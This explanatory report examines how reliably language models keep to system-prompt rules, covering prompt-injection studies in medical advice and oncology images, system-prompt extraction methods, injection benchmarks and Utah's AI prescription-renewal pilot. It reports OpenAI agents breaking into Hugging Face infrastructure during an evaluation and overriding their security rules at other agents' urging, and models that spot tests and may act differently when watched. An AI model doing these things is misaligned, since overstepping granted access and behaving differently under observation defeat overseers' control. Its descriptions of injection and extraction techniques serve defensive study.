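Mu and colleagues tested how models handle a growing number of rules by adapting the prompt of a real text adventure game. They added between 1 and 20 if-then rules, each requiring certain text when the player typed a particular message. They then triggered every rule in turn, and repeated this 100 times for each number of rules. None of the rules conflicted and nobody attacked the models, yet every model's pass rate fell towards zero as the number of rules approached 20, though o3-mini performed best.

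The scoring exaggerates the fall, because a run passed only if the model followed every rule in it. A model that followed each rule 90 per cent of the time, however many there were, would pass 59 per cent of runs with five rules and 12 per cent with twenty. The test therefore doesn't prove that adding rules makes a model less likely to follow each one. The banned-word lists are better evidence of this, because a reply to the same kind of request was more likely to fail when the prompt contained the extra rule, although some of those replies will have failed only because they used a banned word.

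Strict scoring may still be right for a product. If a clinic's assistant follows seven of its eight instructions but misses the one about chest pain, a score of seven eighths would overstate how well it did.

### Classifier-free guidance

Mu and colleagues also tested a way to strengthen the system prompt without retraining the model. Classifier-free guidance, a method borrowed from image generators, runs the model twice for each token, once with the system prompt and once without it. The difference between the two results shows what the prompt contributes, and the method exaggerates that difference:

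log p̂(w) = log p(w | without) + γ × [log p(w | with) − log p(w | without)]

Here w is a candidate for the next token, and both probabilities also depend on the rest of the conversation. When γ is 1, the probability without the prompt cancels out and the model behaves normally. When γ is 2, the formula amounts to squaring the probability with the prompt and dividing by the probability without it.

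Suppose the patient has asked about a dose and the reply so far is "I". For simplicity, only three words can come next. "Can't" leads to a refusal, "suggest" breaks line 4, and "purple" is nonsense.

| Next word | With the prompt | Without it | Score at γ = 2 | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| can't | 0.600 | 0.200 | 1.80 | 0.91 |
| suggest | 0.380 | 0.799 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| purple | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.40 | 0 |

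"Purple" gets a high score only because it was even less likely without the prompt. If the software just rescaled the three scores to add up to 1, "purple" would rise from 2 to 17 per cent. Mu and colleagues therefore exclude any word whose probability is less than a tenth of the most likely word's, which here means anything below 0.06. The chance of choosing a word that breaks the rule falls from 38 to 9 per cent.

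With γ at 1.7, the original Llama's pass rate rose from 63.3 to 78.2 per cent on distractors and from 51.9 to 57.7 per cent on the handwritten cases. These baselines differ slightly from those in the earlier table because they come from separate runs. The version that had already received both kinds of fine-tuning gained little, perhaps because training had already produced the same improvement. Guidance also roughly doubles the computation and requires the model's raw scores, which companies that sell access to a model often restrict.

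### When a majority outranks the system prompt

Two other studies from 2025 tested whether models respond more to the system prompt's priority or to ordinary social cues. In *Control Illusion*, Geng and colleagues gave models pairs of incompatible instructions. The system prompt might require at least ten sentences on the popularity of Star Wars, for example, while the user required fewer than five. In other versions, both instructions were in the user's message, but one came from a chief executive and the other from an intern, or a majority of professionals backed one of them. According to Zeng's (2025) summary of the results in *Who is In Charge*, the models often ignored the system prompt's priority but strongly favoured the instruction with social authority.

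Zeng then examined the internal activity of one model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on 120,000 prompts of this kind. Classifiers trained on that activity could predict which instruction the model would follow before it generated any text, so the model did represent the conflict internally. But when Zeng calculated how much each instruction contributed to the first token of the reply, the system prompt's contribution matched or exceeded the user's in only 6.5 per cent of cases. The contribution of the majority's instruction matched or exceeded that of the minority's in 71.0 per cent.

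These percentages do not measure obedience, because the first token of a reply gives little information about some of the instructions tested. A reply about Star Wars, for example, can open with the same word whether it runs to four sentences or ten. Zeng also studied only one small model, which was old by 2026. The contrast with social cues is still suggestive, and it fits Ye and colleagues' finding that the style of a text can matter more than its role marker.

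Zeng tried to use the contrast as a remedy by adding the internal pattern for "majority" to conversations where the system and user disagreed. Llama followed the system's instructions more closely, but it also followed the user's more closely.

### Long conversations and long prompts

A model can become less likely to follow a rule as a conversation goes on, even if the user never challenges the rule. One possible reason is dilution: the model distributes a fixed amount of attention over its input to produce each token, and a 200-word system prompt makes up a smaller share of that input as the conversation grows. If dilution were the main cause, giving the system prompt extra attention should help, but Mu and colleagues tried a technique that does this and saw little improvement.

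Their distractor cases favour a different explanation, that the model continues the pattern of earlier replies. For the fine-tuned Llama, adding more examples of an unrelated task made the test harder when the examples were spread over many turns, but not when they were all in one user message. Both versions had the same number of examples, so length alone can't explain the difference. In the version with many turns, the conversation contains off-task replies that appear to be the assistant's own, and a model trained to continue text tends to produce more like them. A clinic's assistant that has strayed from line 3 a few times to chat about football is then more likely to do so again.

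The rules within a long prompt can also conflict with each other. Eight lines make 28 pairs and twenty make 190, and the developer has to notice every pair that could conflict. The instruction hierarchy doesn't resolve these conflicts, since all the lines have the same rank. Guo and colleagues give one of their checking models the rule that the later of two equally ranked instructions wins. Under that rule, the clinic's line on chest pain would take precedence over the line that sends other subjects to the front desk, but only because it comes later. An employee who reordered the lines to tidy the prompt could reverse that result.

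Developers can repeat a rule near the end of the input, as Anthropic does with its reminders. Guo and colleagues tested this and several other additions on GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. Repeating the higher-ranked instruction after the lower one made the model more robust but slightly reduced its general ability. After training on the new conflicts, the model gained little from most of the additions, and some made it worse.

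### Contradictory claims in 287 papers

Neumann and colleagues reviewed what researchers say system prompts can do. They narrowed 923 records from 2022 to 2025 to 287 papers, and noted for each claim whether researchers said system prompts advance or hinder a particular goal. Researchers disagreed about all eight groups of goals.

| Goal | Some researchers report | Others report |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Stating values reduces unsafe replies | Models follow built-in values more reliably than a user's own |
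| Accessibility | Anyone can change behaviour by editing text | Writers are largely guessing at the effect |
| Adaptability | Prompts fit a model to a field or persona | A persona's effect may be mostly random |
| Performance | Well-designed instructions raise accuracy | Prompts have no measurable effect |
| Stability | Explicit priorities keep behaviour consistent | Models sometimes favour the lower-ranked instruction |
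| Security | Defensive text blocks many attacks | Attackers extract most prompts they try for |
| Implementation | Longer, more specific prompts work best | Shorter prompts work best |
| Auditability | Documentation makes prompts traceable | Effects change with the model and small changes of wording |

Many of these claims are probably true of the models and tasks studied. Llama's score on the same distractors ranged from 29 to 83 per cent depending on its training, so two careful studies could easily disagree about whether language models follow their system prompts. The review shows how unsettled the field was, but it records claims without weighing the size of each effect, and it stops in 2025, before the newest training methods.

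### The case for prompt-level rules

Prompt-level rules are quick to write and change, but a long prompt adds some delay and cost to every reply. Some of the researchers in Neumann's review found that prompts were faster and cheaper than fine-tuning and gave strong results on specialised tasks.

Prompts can also express distinctions that ordinary code can't. The email assistant had to recognise that a complaint to Tim Cook about a subscription is not a sales email, even though the user called it a "cold email". Like the clinic's line 6, this requires a judgement about language, so permissions and word lists aren't enough.

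The third argument is that newer models keep to their prompts better. GPT-5-Mini passed 82 per cent of the handwritten RealGuardrails cases and 88 per cent of the distractors, against GPT-4o's 65 and 55 per cent in 2025. The two research groups may have graded replies differently, so the comparison is rough. Guo and colleagues then trained GPT-5-Mini on their conflicts, with these results in per cent:

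| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| RealGuardrails, handwritten | 82 | 89 |
| RealGuardrails, distractors | 88 | 95 |
| System and user in conflict | 84 | 95 |
| Developer and user in conflict | 83 | 95 |
| System and developer in conflict | 86 | 86 |
| Chats in which it beat OpenAI's older o1 | 71 | 66 |

The three rows on conflicts between roles come from conversations in which people tried to make earlier OpenAI models fail. The row on conflicts between developer and user is the most relevant to a clinic, and it shows failures falling from 17 to 5 per cent. The last row suggests that the model may have become slightly worse for ordinary work.

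The training also made written rules more effective. When Guo and colleagues put a safety policy in the system prompt, the trained model gave unsafe replies 0.7 per cent of the time, compared with 6.6 per cent before training, and it remained about as helpful. This is probably the best evidence that a paragraph of instructions can substantially change a model's behaviour, provided the model has learned to give it priority.

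Small open models have improved as well. Chen and colleagues divided each model's score under conflict by its score on the same task without conflict. Training on their artificial conflicts raised this ratio by an average of 34.3 points for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 points for Google's Gemma4-12B-it. The tests covered six languages and included conflicts unlike any in the training data. Average scores on tasks without conflict changed by less than two points. In a few cases the ratio exceeded 100 per cent, meaning the model scored higher with conflict than without it. Chen and colleagues regard this as over-defence and think the training needs some examples without conflict.

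A developer can't rely on a model's general safety record to predict how well it will keep to a product's rules, so a clinic would need to test its own eight-line system prompt. Hazan, Habler and colleagues (2025), in *Security Steerability is All You Need*, tested 14 open models on harmless product rules, such as a ban on travel advice from a weather assistant, and on standard jailbreaks for dangerous content. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.1. With so few models, a moderate correlation remains possible, but some models did much better on one test than the other. Llama 3.2 1B, for example, was good at refusing dangerous requests and very poor at keeping to a product's rules.

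The case is weakest where people keep trying to break the rules. Chen and colleagues did not test attacks designed against their trained models, but Guo and colleagues did. They paid 127 people to break particular rules and split a bounty, usually $510, among those who succeeded. Participants could revise each message after seeing the reply.

| System | Tasks in which someone broke the rule | Success per attempt |
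|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| After training | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| After training, with a filter on replies | 7.1% | 0.2% |

Participants averaged 52 attempts per task against the trained model without the filter, so even a failure rate of 0.4 per cent per attempt left roughly one rule in nine broken. The filter was a second copy of the same model that checked each reply against the order of authority. In another experiment, Guo and colleagues trained a model to attack the finished system. The attacker's success rate started low and rose throughout training, though more slowly with the filter in place.

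More capable models do not always follow this order of priority either. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure during an evaluation, apparently to find information that would help with their tasks. Chen and colleagues, citing OpenAI's account, report that the agents' system messages contained security rules, but some agents treated messages from other agents as permission to override those rules.

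## How rules are bypassed: an experiment with medical advice

A language model cannot reliably check who wrote a piece of text, so a message from another agent can pass for permission from someone in charge. This is one of five weaknesses that people exploit to bypass prompt-level rules, and a single attack can combine several of them.

| Weakness | How it defeats a rule | At the invented clinic |
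|---|---|---|
| The model can't verify authorship | An attacker's words arrive in the role of someone else | Malicious software adds a sentence to a patient's message |
| Claimed authority or evidence sways the model | A false credential or citation makes a forbidden reply look justified | A message cites an invented guideline on a drug |
| A reworded request no longer matches the rule | The model doesn't connect the request with the thing forbidden | Line 4 bans comment on "any medicine", but a question about a herbal remedy may not seem to fall under it |
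| Instructions and reading matter share one input | The model obeys a command inside a document that it should only read | A referral letter contains a sentence addressed to the assistant |
| A disclosed prompt reveals gaps and exceptions | The reader learns which cases the developer overlooked | Anyone who reads the eight lines can see that they don't mention supplements |

Injected text can succeed much more often when it claims authority. *LongPIBench* (2026), a set of injection tests with long inputs, included a task in which a small open model, deepseek-llm-7b-chat, summarised emails. Injected text that claimed authority succeeded in 79 per cent of cases, compared with 34 to 41 per cent for five other simple methods. This is one task on one rather old model, so the gap may be a different size for other tasks and models.

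Rewording tends to work better over several messages. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 commercial models, and SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports some of the results. Against GPT-5.4, 2.7 per cent of single-message attacks succeeded, compared with 24.7 per cent of those spread over a conversation. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 3.6 and 16.2 per cent. According to Cisco, real attackers reword refused requests, split a task into parts, adopt personas and escalate gradually. Three Amazon models were more vulnerable to single messages, so a model's score on one test did not reliably predict its score on the other. Cisco calls all of this prompt injection, although much of it sounds like jailbreaking. It also tested the models outside any product, so its figures are little help in judging how well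 a particular developer's rules work.

### A message altered on its way to the model

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, 2025) tests what happens when someone tampers with a patient's messages. For example, a pregnant woman might ask a chatbot about nausea, and malicious code in her browser, perhaps in an extension, could add hidden text to her question before it leaves her computer. The model would receive a single user message and couldn't tell which words she typed.

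In an ordinary jailbreak the user is the attacker, but here the user is a patient and the victim. Suspending her account would achieve nothing, and a warning about misuse would only confuse her. As far as she knows, she asked an ordinary question, so she has no reason to distrust the reply.

An attacker with this much control over a browser could probably rewrite the chatbot's reply on the screen without manipulating the model. The experiment may therefore be more useful as a guide to situations where the attacker controls only part of the model's input. Lee and colleagues mention several, including web searches, document processing and electronic health records.

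For the main experiment, they wrote 12 clinical scenarios and ran them on three small commercial models of a kind that health services with limited resources often use. Each dialogue had six turns:

1. The patient describes a complaint.
2. The model assesses it.
3. The patient asks about treatment.
4. The model makes its main recommendation.
5. The patient asks whether the treatment is safe.
6. The model gives follow-up advice.

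In the altered dialogues, a program inserted the attacker's text at turn 3. In seven scenarios, this text used the patient's own details to promote either the herbal product red ginseng or the opioid oxycodone. In the other five, it used invented meta-analyses or guideline excerpts to promote more dangerous treatments, such as thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy. Lee and colleagues ran every scenario on each model three times with the inserted text and three times without it, for a total of 108 dialogues of each type.

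### What the models recommended

The models gave the unsafe advice at turn 4 in 102 of the 108 altered dialogues (94.4 per cent) and in 4 of the 108 controls (3.7 per cent). The unsafe advice was still present at turn 6 in 75 of the altered dialogues, even though the patient had asked about safety in between.

| Model | Unsafe advice at turn 4 | Unsafe advice at turn 6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
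| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30 of 36 | 14 of 36 |

Claude 3 Haiku accounted for all six failed attacks. It refused to recommend thalidomide all three times, and it resisted in three of its six dialogues about oxycodone for a severe cough, with or without fever.

The figure of 75 slightly overstates how long the manipulation lasted, because some of the inappropriate advice would have appeared without an attack. In the opioid scenarios, the models made an inappropriate recommendation at turn 6 in 18 of 36 altered dialogues, but they also made mildly inappropriate ones in 10 of 36 controls.

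Ginseng may be the most realistic danger of the substances, even though it sounds the least alarming, because anyone can buy it. A patient who wants thalidomide or oxycodone has to go through a doctor and a pharmacist. The attack worked in all 45 dialogues that promoted ginseng alone, and the advice lasted to turn 6 in 41 of them. The imaginary patients included one with cancer and one with blood in their stool, for whom delaying proper treatment could be serious.

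In October 2025, Lee and colleagues tested the thalidomide scenario on three of that year's flagship models. This time, code on the patient's side of the connection added the hidden instructions to the first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended thalidomide in all five runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in four of five. In the fifth, it began to reflect the injected text and then corrected itself. No model recommended the drug in the control runs.

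Five runs can show that the attack was possible, but not how often it would work. Even five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate of about half. The attack on the flagship models was also refined and came at a different point in the conversation, so the results don't show that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was easier to manipulate than Claude 3 Haiku.

### Would a written rule have helped?

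The article's methods section mentions no system prompt and no safety rules from a developer. Going by that description, the experiment tested the safeguards that providers had trained into their models, so any conclusion about written rules has to be inferred from the results.

If the models had been working under line 4 of the clinic's prompt, a hidden command to recommend a drug would have conflicted with the developer's rule. The command would have had the same authority as a user's message, and models usually, though not reliably, follow the developer's instructions in such conflicts. The rule would therefore probably have reduced the 94 per cent figure.

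Invented evidence is harder to guard against, because the instruction hierarchy ranks instructions, and a guideline excerpt is a claim of fact. A model could follow the hierarchy correctly and still treat a forged excerpt as true. This matters most for assistants that are allowed to discuss treatment, such as the one for midwives in Zanzibar, because a forged guideline could lead to a dangerous answer on a subject that the prompt permits.

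Lee and colleagues recommend several layers of defence, including input checks, output monitoring and verification by more than one model. They doubt that filtering recommendations afterwards would be enough, since manipulated advice looks much like ordinary advice. That seems right for ginseng, but a filter with access to the patient's record could flag a recommendation of thalidomide during pregnancy, whatever argument led the model to make it.

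### Instructions hidden in medical images

An attacker can also put text in an image. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (*Nature Communications*, 2025), Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues asked four models to describe images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, including scans, endoscopy pictures, tissue slides and photographs of skin. In some runs, they added an instruction to report that the organ was healthy, either in the accompanying text, in the image itself or in the preceding image. Some of the instructions inside images were so faint or small that a person would probably overlook them.

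| Model | Cancers missed, no injection | Cancers missed, with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

These models were poor at finding cancers even without interference, and all now have successors. How the attack can enter is still relevant, because a hospital may receive an image on a disc from an outside radiologist, and its staff could pass it to a model without noticing the added words.

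Clusmann and colleagues added no system prompt, but they tested one written safeguard, a sentence appended to the user's prompt that reminded the model to meet the highest ethical standards. It cut the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8 to 27.8 per cent but made no significant difference to the other three models. Having a second copy of the model look for malicious content and review the first answer didn't help those three either. The second copy worked from the same image and presumably had the same weakness.

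Another short warning worked more generally. In a study in *Communications Medicine*, researchers gave chatbots patient scenarios containing made-up medical terms, and the chatbots often wrote detailed answers about conditions that don't exist. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI chatbots spread medical misinformation, Mount Sinai finds*, a one-sentence caution that the information might be inaccurate significantly reduced these errors. This shows that a written instruction can make a model less likely to accept false information, but the study didn't test whether the instruction would hold up against someone trying to defeat it.

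### False claims that contain no command

A document can mislead a model even if it contains no instructions. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, in New York, and elsewhere tested nine models with more than a million prompts. Genetic Literacy Project's *AI medical advice* (2026) reports that the models could repeat false medical claims that appeared in realistic hospital notes or social media discussions. eMarketer's *ChatGPT Health shows inconsistent safety safeguards in high-risk medical scenarios*, which appears to describe the same study, reports that the models accepted misinformation in 32 per cent of the original prompts. In one example, a discharge note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk, and several models did not flag this as unsafe.

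A filter that searches for hidden commands would find none in that note, so the developer has to protect the source, for instance by letting only authorised staff edit the records the assistant reads. This would also have limits, because authorised staff make mistakes.

### Getting a model to disclose its prompt

An attacker who knows the system prompt can see where the rules are vague and which exceptions they allow. The first systematic methods for extracting prompts appeared around 2024. One used a fixed set of hand-written requests, another used a substitute model to refine its questions, and a third used a model trained to infer the prompt from ordinary replies.

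In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared these methods with their own, an AI agent that chooses its next approach based on what has worked so far. They tested all four methods on GPT-4o with a known prompt of 1,168 tokens and scored how closely each result matched the prompt's meaning, with 1 as a perfect match. The older methods scored between 0.36 and 0.70, and the agent scored 0.73. On DeepSeek V3, an easier target, the hand-written collection scored 0.95 and the agent scored 0.75.

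Zheng and colleagues also report that their agent succeeded against all 41 commercial models it tried. This figure calls for caution because the researchers had no true prompt to compare with for most of the models, so they counted an attempt as a success if different approaches produced similar answers. Only 2 per cent of the results reproduced a prompt word for word. Another 68 per cent were weak paraphrases, containing little more than the model's identity and some general principles. Eleven of the models named the wrong developer. The researchers reached the models through an API, where some may have had no system prompt and may have described how they usually behave.

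The evidence is stronger for prompts that were also available from another source. The agent's version of Grok's prompt scored 0.89 against the text xAI had published, and its version of the prompt for Gemini CLI, an open-source programming tool from Google, scored 0.87.

The newest of these results come from *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, published by Li, Lin and colleagues in November 2026. They tested GPT-4o with 150 prompts, ranging from about 100 tokens to more than 4,000, and found that as the prompts became longer and more structured, an existing method recovered less of them. Their own method, which rebuilds a prompt section by section, recovered 31 per cent of the important terms on average, compared with 20 per cent for the best older method.

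Similarity scores can mislead. In one example, the true prompt tells an agent to read a user's calendar and summarise upcoming events, while a false version tells it to refuse to do either. Several common measures still score the two texts as 84 to 97 per cent alike.

This may explain why the two studies seem to differ on how well it works to tell a model not to reveal its prompt. Zheng and colleagues found that such a rule reduced similarity by only 6 per cent on average and slightly increased it for Claude Opus 4.5. In Li's test, similarity also fell modestly, from 81 to 73 per cent, but the share of important terms recovered dropped from 50 to 15 per cent. The rule seems to have protected much of the detail but not the general subject. None of the attacks in Li's test was designed to bypass the rule, so a determined attacker would probably recover more.

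Li and colleagues then measured how much a stolen prompt helps with a later injection. Their injection succeeded in 13 per cent of cases without one and in 77 per cent with the prompt their method had extracted. But the two injections were also worded differently, and the one used without a stolen prompt was a crude command of a kind that models have often seen in training. Even the worst extraction method, which recovered almost none of the important terms, raised the success rate to 41 per cent. The change of wording may therefore account for a good part of the increase. The target sentence was also harmless, so the result doesn't show how often a stolen prompt would help someone obtain dangerous advice.

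Disclosing a system prompt need not cause serious harm. Anthropic publishes its prompts, and the security organisation OWASP advises developers not to treat theirs as secrets. But disclosure helps people who are looking for gaps in a prompt's rules. Mindgard's *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)* claims that the security company exploited the system prompt of Doctronic, a medical chatbot in use in Utah, to make it give dangerous advice.

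### How well the models of 2026 resist injection

Providers have made rapid progress since Lee's experiment. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded in several published tests. The tests used different attackers and scoring methods, so only results from the same test can be compared.

| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, indirect injection, 1 attempt | 0.2% |
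| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Web browsing, model alone | 3.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Web browsing, with added safeguards | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct injection by OpenAI's automated attacker | 0.05% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's test of direct injection | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's test of indirect injection | 2.87% |

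The test by Gray Swan, a security company, uses 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). The results in the table come from a comparison that Anthropic published. The figures for GPT-6 Sol come from *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), a report on a small news site that attributes them to OpenAI.

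Newer Claude models seem to have kept or extended these gains. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, the model roughly matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test reported. But it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in Anthropic's tests of agents, so resistance to injection does not guarantee caution towards the user. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports that resistance to injection also improved in Claude Haiku 5.5, a distant successor to the small Claude model in Lee's experiment.

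Attacks are much more likely to succeed when the attacker can try repeatedly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks in an earlier Gray Swan test had success rates of 4.7 per cent for one attempt, 33.6 per cent for ten and 63 per cent for 100. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7 per cent chance of success, the last figure would have been above 99 per cent. Some defences probably held however often the attacker tried, while others failed quickly.

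The setting matters just as much. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted programming environment, according to VentureBeat. When the same model used a graphical interface with extended reasoning, the success rate was 17.8 per cent for a single attempt and 78.6 per cent by the 200th. Added safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1 per cent.

A low attack success rate can also mean that the attacker was weak. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to find successful injections by practising against other models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) says the company's latest models had already reached the ceiling of commonly used tests, but its earlier models were highly vulnerable to the new attacker. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of scenarios against GPT-5.1, while human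 testers succeeded in only a small share.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol. That model's failure rate was 0.05 per cent partly because it had been trained against the same attacker that later tested it. The 20 per cent in the Gray Swan comparison is a reminder that other attackers may find other methods that work.

### What these tests leave out

Few of the published goals resemble bad medical advice. The Hacker News' *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) lists eight sample conversations from OpenAI's work, on subjects such as stolen passwords, fraudulent payments and malicious scripts. None has a medical goal, though OpenAI may test such goals as well. Detecting that a reply recommends the wrong drug is harder than detecting that an agent has sent a password to a stranger, because it takes medical knowledge.

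A model may also be easier to trick into producing false content than into taking a forbidden action. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) describes 3,000 injections in industrial paperwork, such as customs classification and quality inspection, of which 65.1 per cent succeeded. Attempts at falsification succeeded most often in every task, at rates from 74 to 97 per cent. Attempts to extract data or break the document's format succeeded 61 to 71 per cent of the time. Industrial paperwork is very different from medical advice, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model that protects passwords will also reject a forged guideline.

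Developers may not get the protection the tested product had. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the zero in the table depends on Auto Mode, a feature of products such as Claude Cowork. One layer scans incoming material for hidden instructions, and another blocks dangerous actions. A clinic that uses the model through an API would need to find out which layers it gets, and would probably have to build its own check for medical advice. The published scores don't measure whether the model would follow the clinic's eight lines.

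Providers also choose what to publish. In a comparison of models from spring 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported injection results for four kinds of use and OpenAI for one, while Google reported none. Independent tests can fill some of the gaps, but many come from companies that sell protection. PromptArmor, for example, claims successful attacks on leading models from every provider in *FrontierBreach*, its test of long office tasks.

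Finally, a model may detect that it is being tested. Help Net Security reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, flagged possible tests more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model is more careful when a conversation looks like a test, its published scores will overstate its performance with patients.

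## Utah's AI prescription renewals: limits placed outside the chatbot

Even when a model fails to detect an attack, ordinary software can block actions based on the model's output. Utah is testing such limits, along with review by doctors, in a pilot that lets an AI system renew prescriptions. The state announced the pilot on 6 January 2026 with Doctronic, a New York company that runs a medical chatbot and a telehealth clinic. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), no other state had approved a program that let an AI system legally take part in renewal decisions.

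The law normally reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a state agency, can relax enforcement for a company that accepts its conditions. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the conditions for Doctronic. Despite the title, the parties signed it in October 2025. The agreement runs for 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more. Injured patients keep their usual legal remedies.

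The system may renew a Utah resident's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a medicine, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. Doctronic charged $4 per renewal at launch, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

### From identity check to pharmacy

Suppose a man in rural Utah has no refills left for apixaban, a blood thinner. The plan in the agreement would take him through these steps:

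1. He opens a free account, and an outside service confirms his identity.
2. He photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Image-recognition software matches the name to his identity and reads the drug and dose.
3. The system looks up his history at Surescripts, a national network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it refers him to a doctor.
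4. The chatbot asks why he takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, symptoms, recent illness and laboratory tests.
5. The AI decides whether clinical guidelines support a renewal, and refers doubtful cases to a doctor licensed in Utah.
6. During the first phase, a doctor reviews the renewal. It then goes to his pharmacy with a notice that an AI system produced it.

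The live version may differ slightly. Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026) reported that patients choose from a list of their earlier prescriptions. The doctor who first prescribed the apixaban gets no alert about the renewal, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). However, Doctronic sends the data to Surescripts, where other doctors' systems can find it.

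### The safeguards and who has checked them

The table combines the safeguards in the agreement with those Doctronic's executives described in MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot*. The agreement specifies what the AI must ask and when it must refer a case, but not whether those rules are in a system prompt, the model's training or code. Classifications marked "probably" are inferences.

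| Safeguard | Kind of control | Outside verification reported |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check, and a check that the patient is in Utah | Software check | An outside service confirms identity; none for location |
| Match between the patient and the photographed label | Software check that relies on image recognition | None |
| Surescripts lookup | Software check | None for Doctronic's use of the records |
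| List of about 190 permitted drugs | Software check, according to the company | Utah clinicians reviewed the choice of drugs; the state says "hard stops" block controlled substances |
| No new prescriptions or changed doses | Software check, according to the company | None |
| Interaction checks against First Databank, a commercial drug database | Software check | None for Doctronic's use of the database |
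| Questions about health and side effects | Probably a prompt-level rule | Independent review of the pilot's data has begun |
| Referral when records conflict | Probably a software check | As above |
| Referral when a case is complex or worrying | Probably a prompt-level rule | As above |
| "Guardian" AI that monitors conversations | Filter, a software check that relies on a model | None |
| Limited renewals without a clinician's visit | Probably a software check | None |
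| Doctors' review of the first 250 patients before the prescription goes out, the next 1,000 afterwards, then 5–10 per cent of renewals a month | Human decision | Doctronic employs the doctors; independent review has begun |
| Right of patients and pharmacists to ask for a doctor | Human decision | None, though the pharmacists are themselves outsiders |
| Decision logs, monthly reports and the state's power to end the pilot | Human decision, based on software records | The state reads the reports |

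Most of the safeguards that matter if the model fails are outside it, which is better than forbidding the same things in a prompt. But almost all the public evidence that they work comes from Doctronic or from Utah, which approved the pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, concludes that the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm "to typical users", but it doesn't describe a test in which anyone tried to defeat them.

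Doctronic's main evidence before launch was its own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 per cent of cases. The study did not test prescription renewals. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that Utah should have required data on refills before the launch (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, The Philadelphia Inquirer).

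The doctors' review of the first 250 patients might also include no one on a particular blood thinner. If each patient renewed one medicine, the review would average 1.3 patients per drug. Becker's Hospital Review, citing Politico, described a stricter rule covering the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The review in the signed agreement applies to the first 250 patients overall, and the agreement doesn't mention classes.

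### What happens if the model is misled

In March 2026, Mindgard reported that Doctronic's public chatbot could be led to disclose its instructions and give unsafe advice. Doctronic and the state replied that a separate, more tightly limited system handles Utah's renewals. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, told MedCity News that this system gets the list of medicines from the patient's records, renews only what a clinician has already prescribed and checks doses against outside databases. He argued that someone might persuade the chatbot to say it will prescribe another drug, but the chatbot can't change the code that issues prescriptions. Mindgard's founder said his firm could neither prove nor disprove that a separate system existed.

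If Pavelle's description is accurate, his argument is sound but limited. As with the invented clinic's booking system, the wording of a request has no effect on the list, but the list controls only which drugs the system may renew.

| What the model wrongly approves or says | Would the drug list stop it? | What else might stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A prescription for oxycodone | Yes | Surescripts lookup |
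| A listed drug that the patient has never taken | No | Surescripts lookup |
| Three times the usual dose of a listed drug | No, because the published list has no doses | Comparison with the last prescription |
| Apixaban for a patient who hides signs of bleeding | No | A doctor or pharmacist who doubts the answers |
| A listed drug that a hospital doctor has just stopped | No | The patient's full medical record |
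| Apixaban for a patient who has started buying ibuprofen | No | The interaction check, if the patient mentions ibuprofen |
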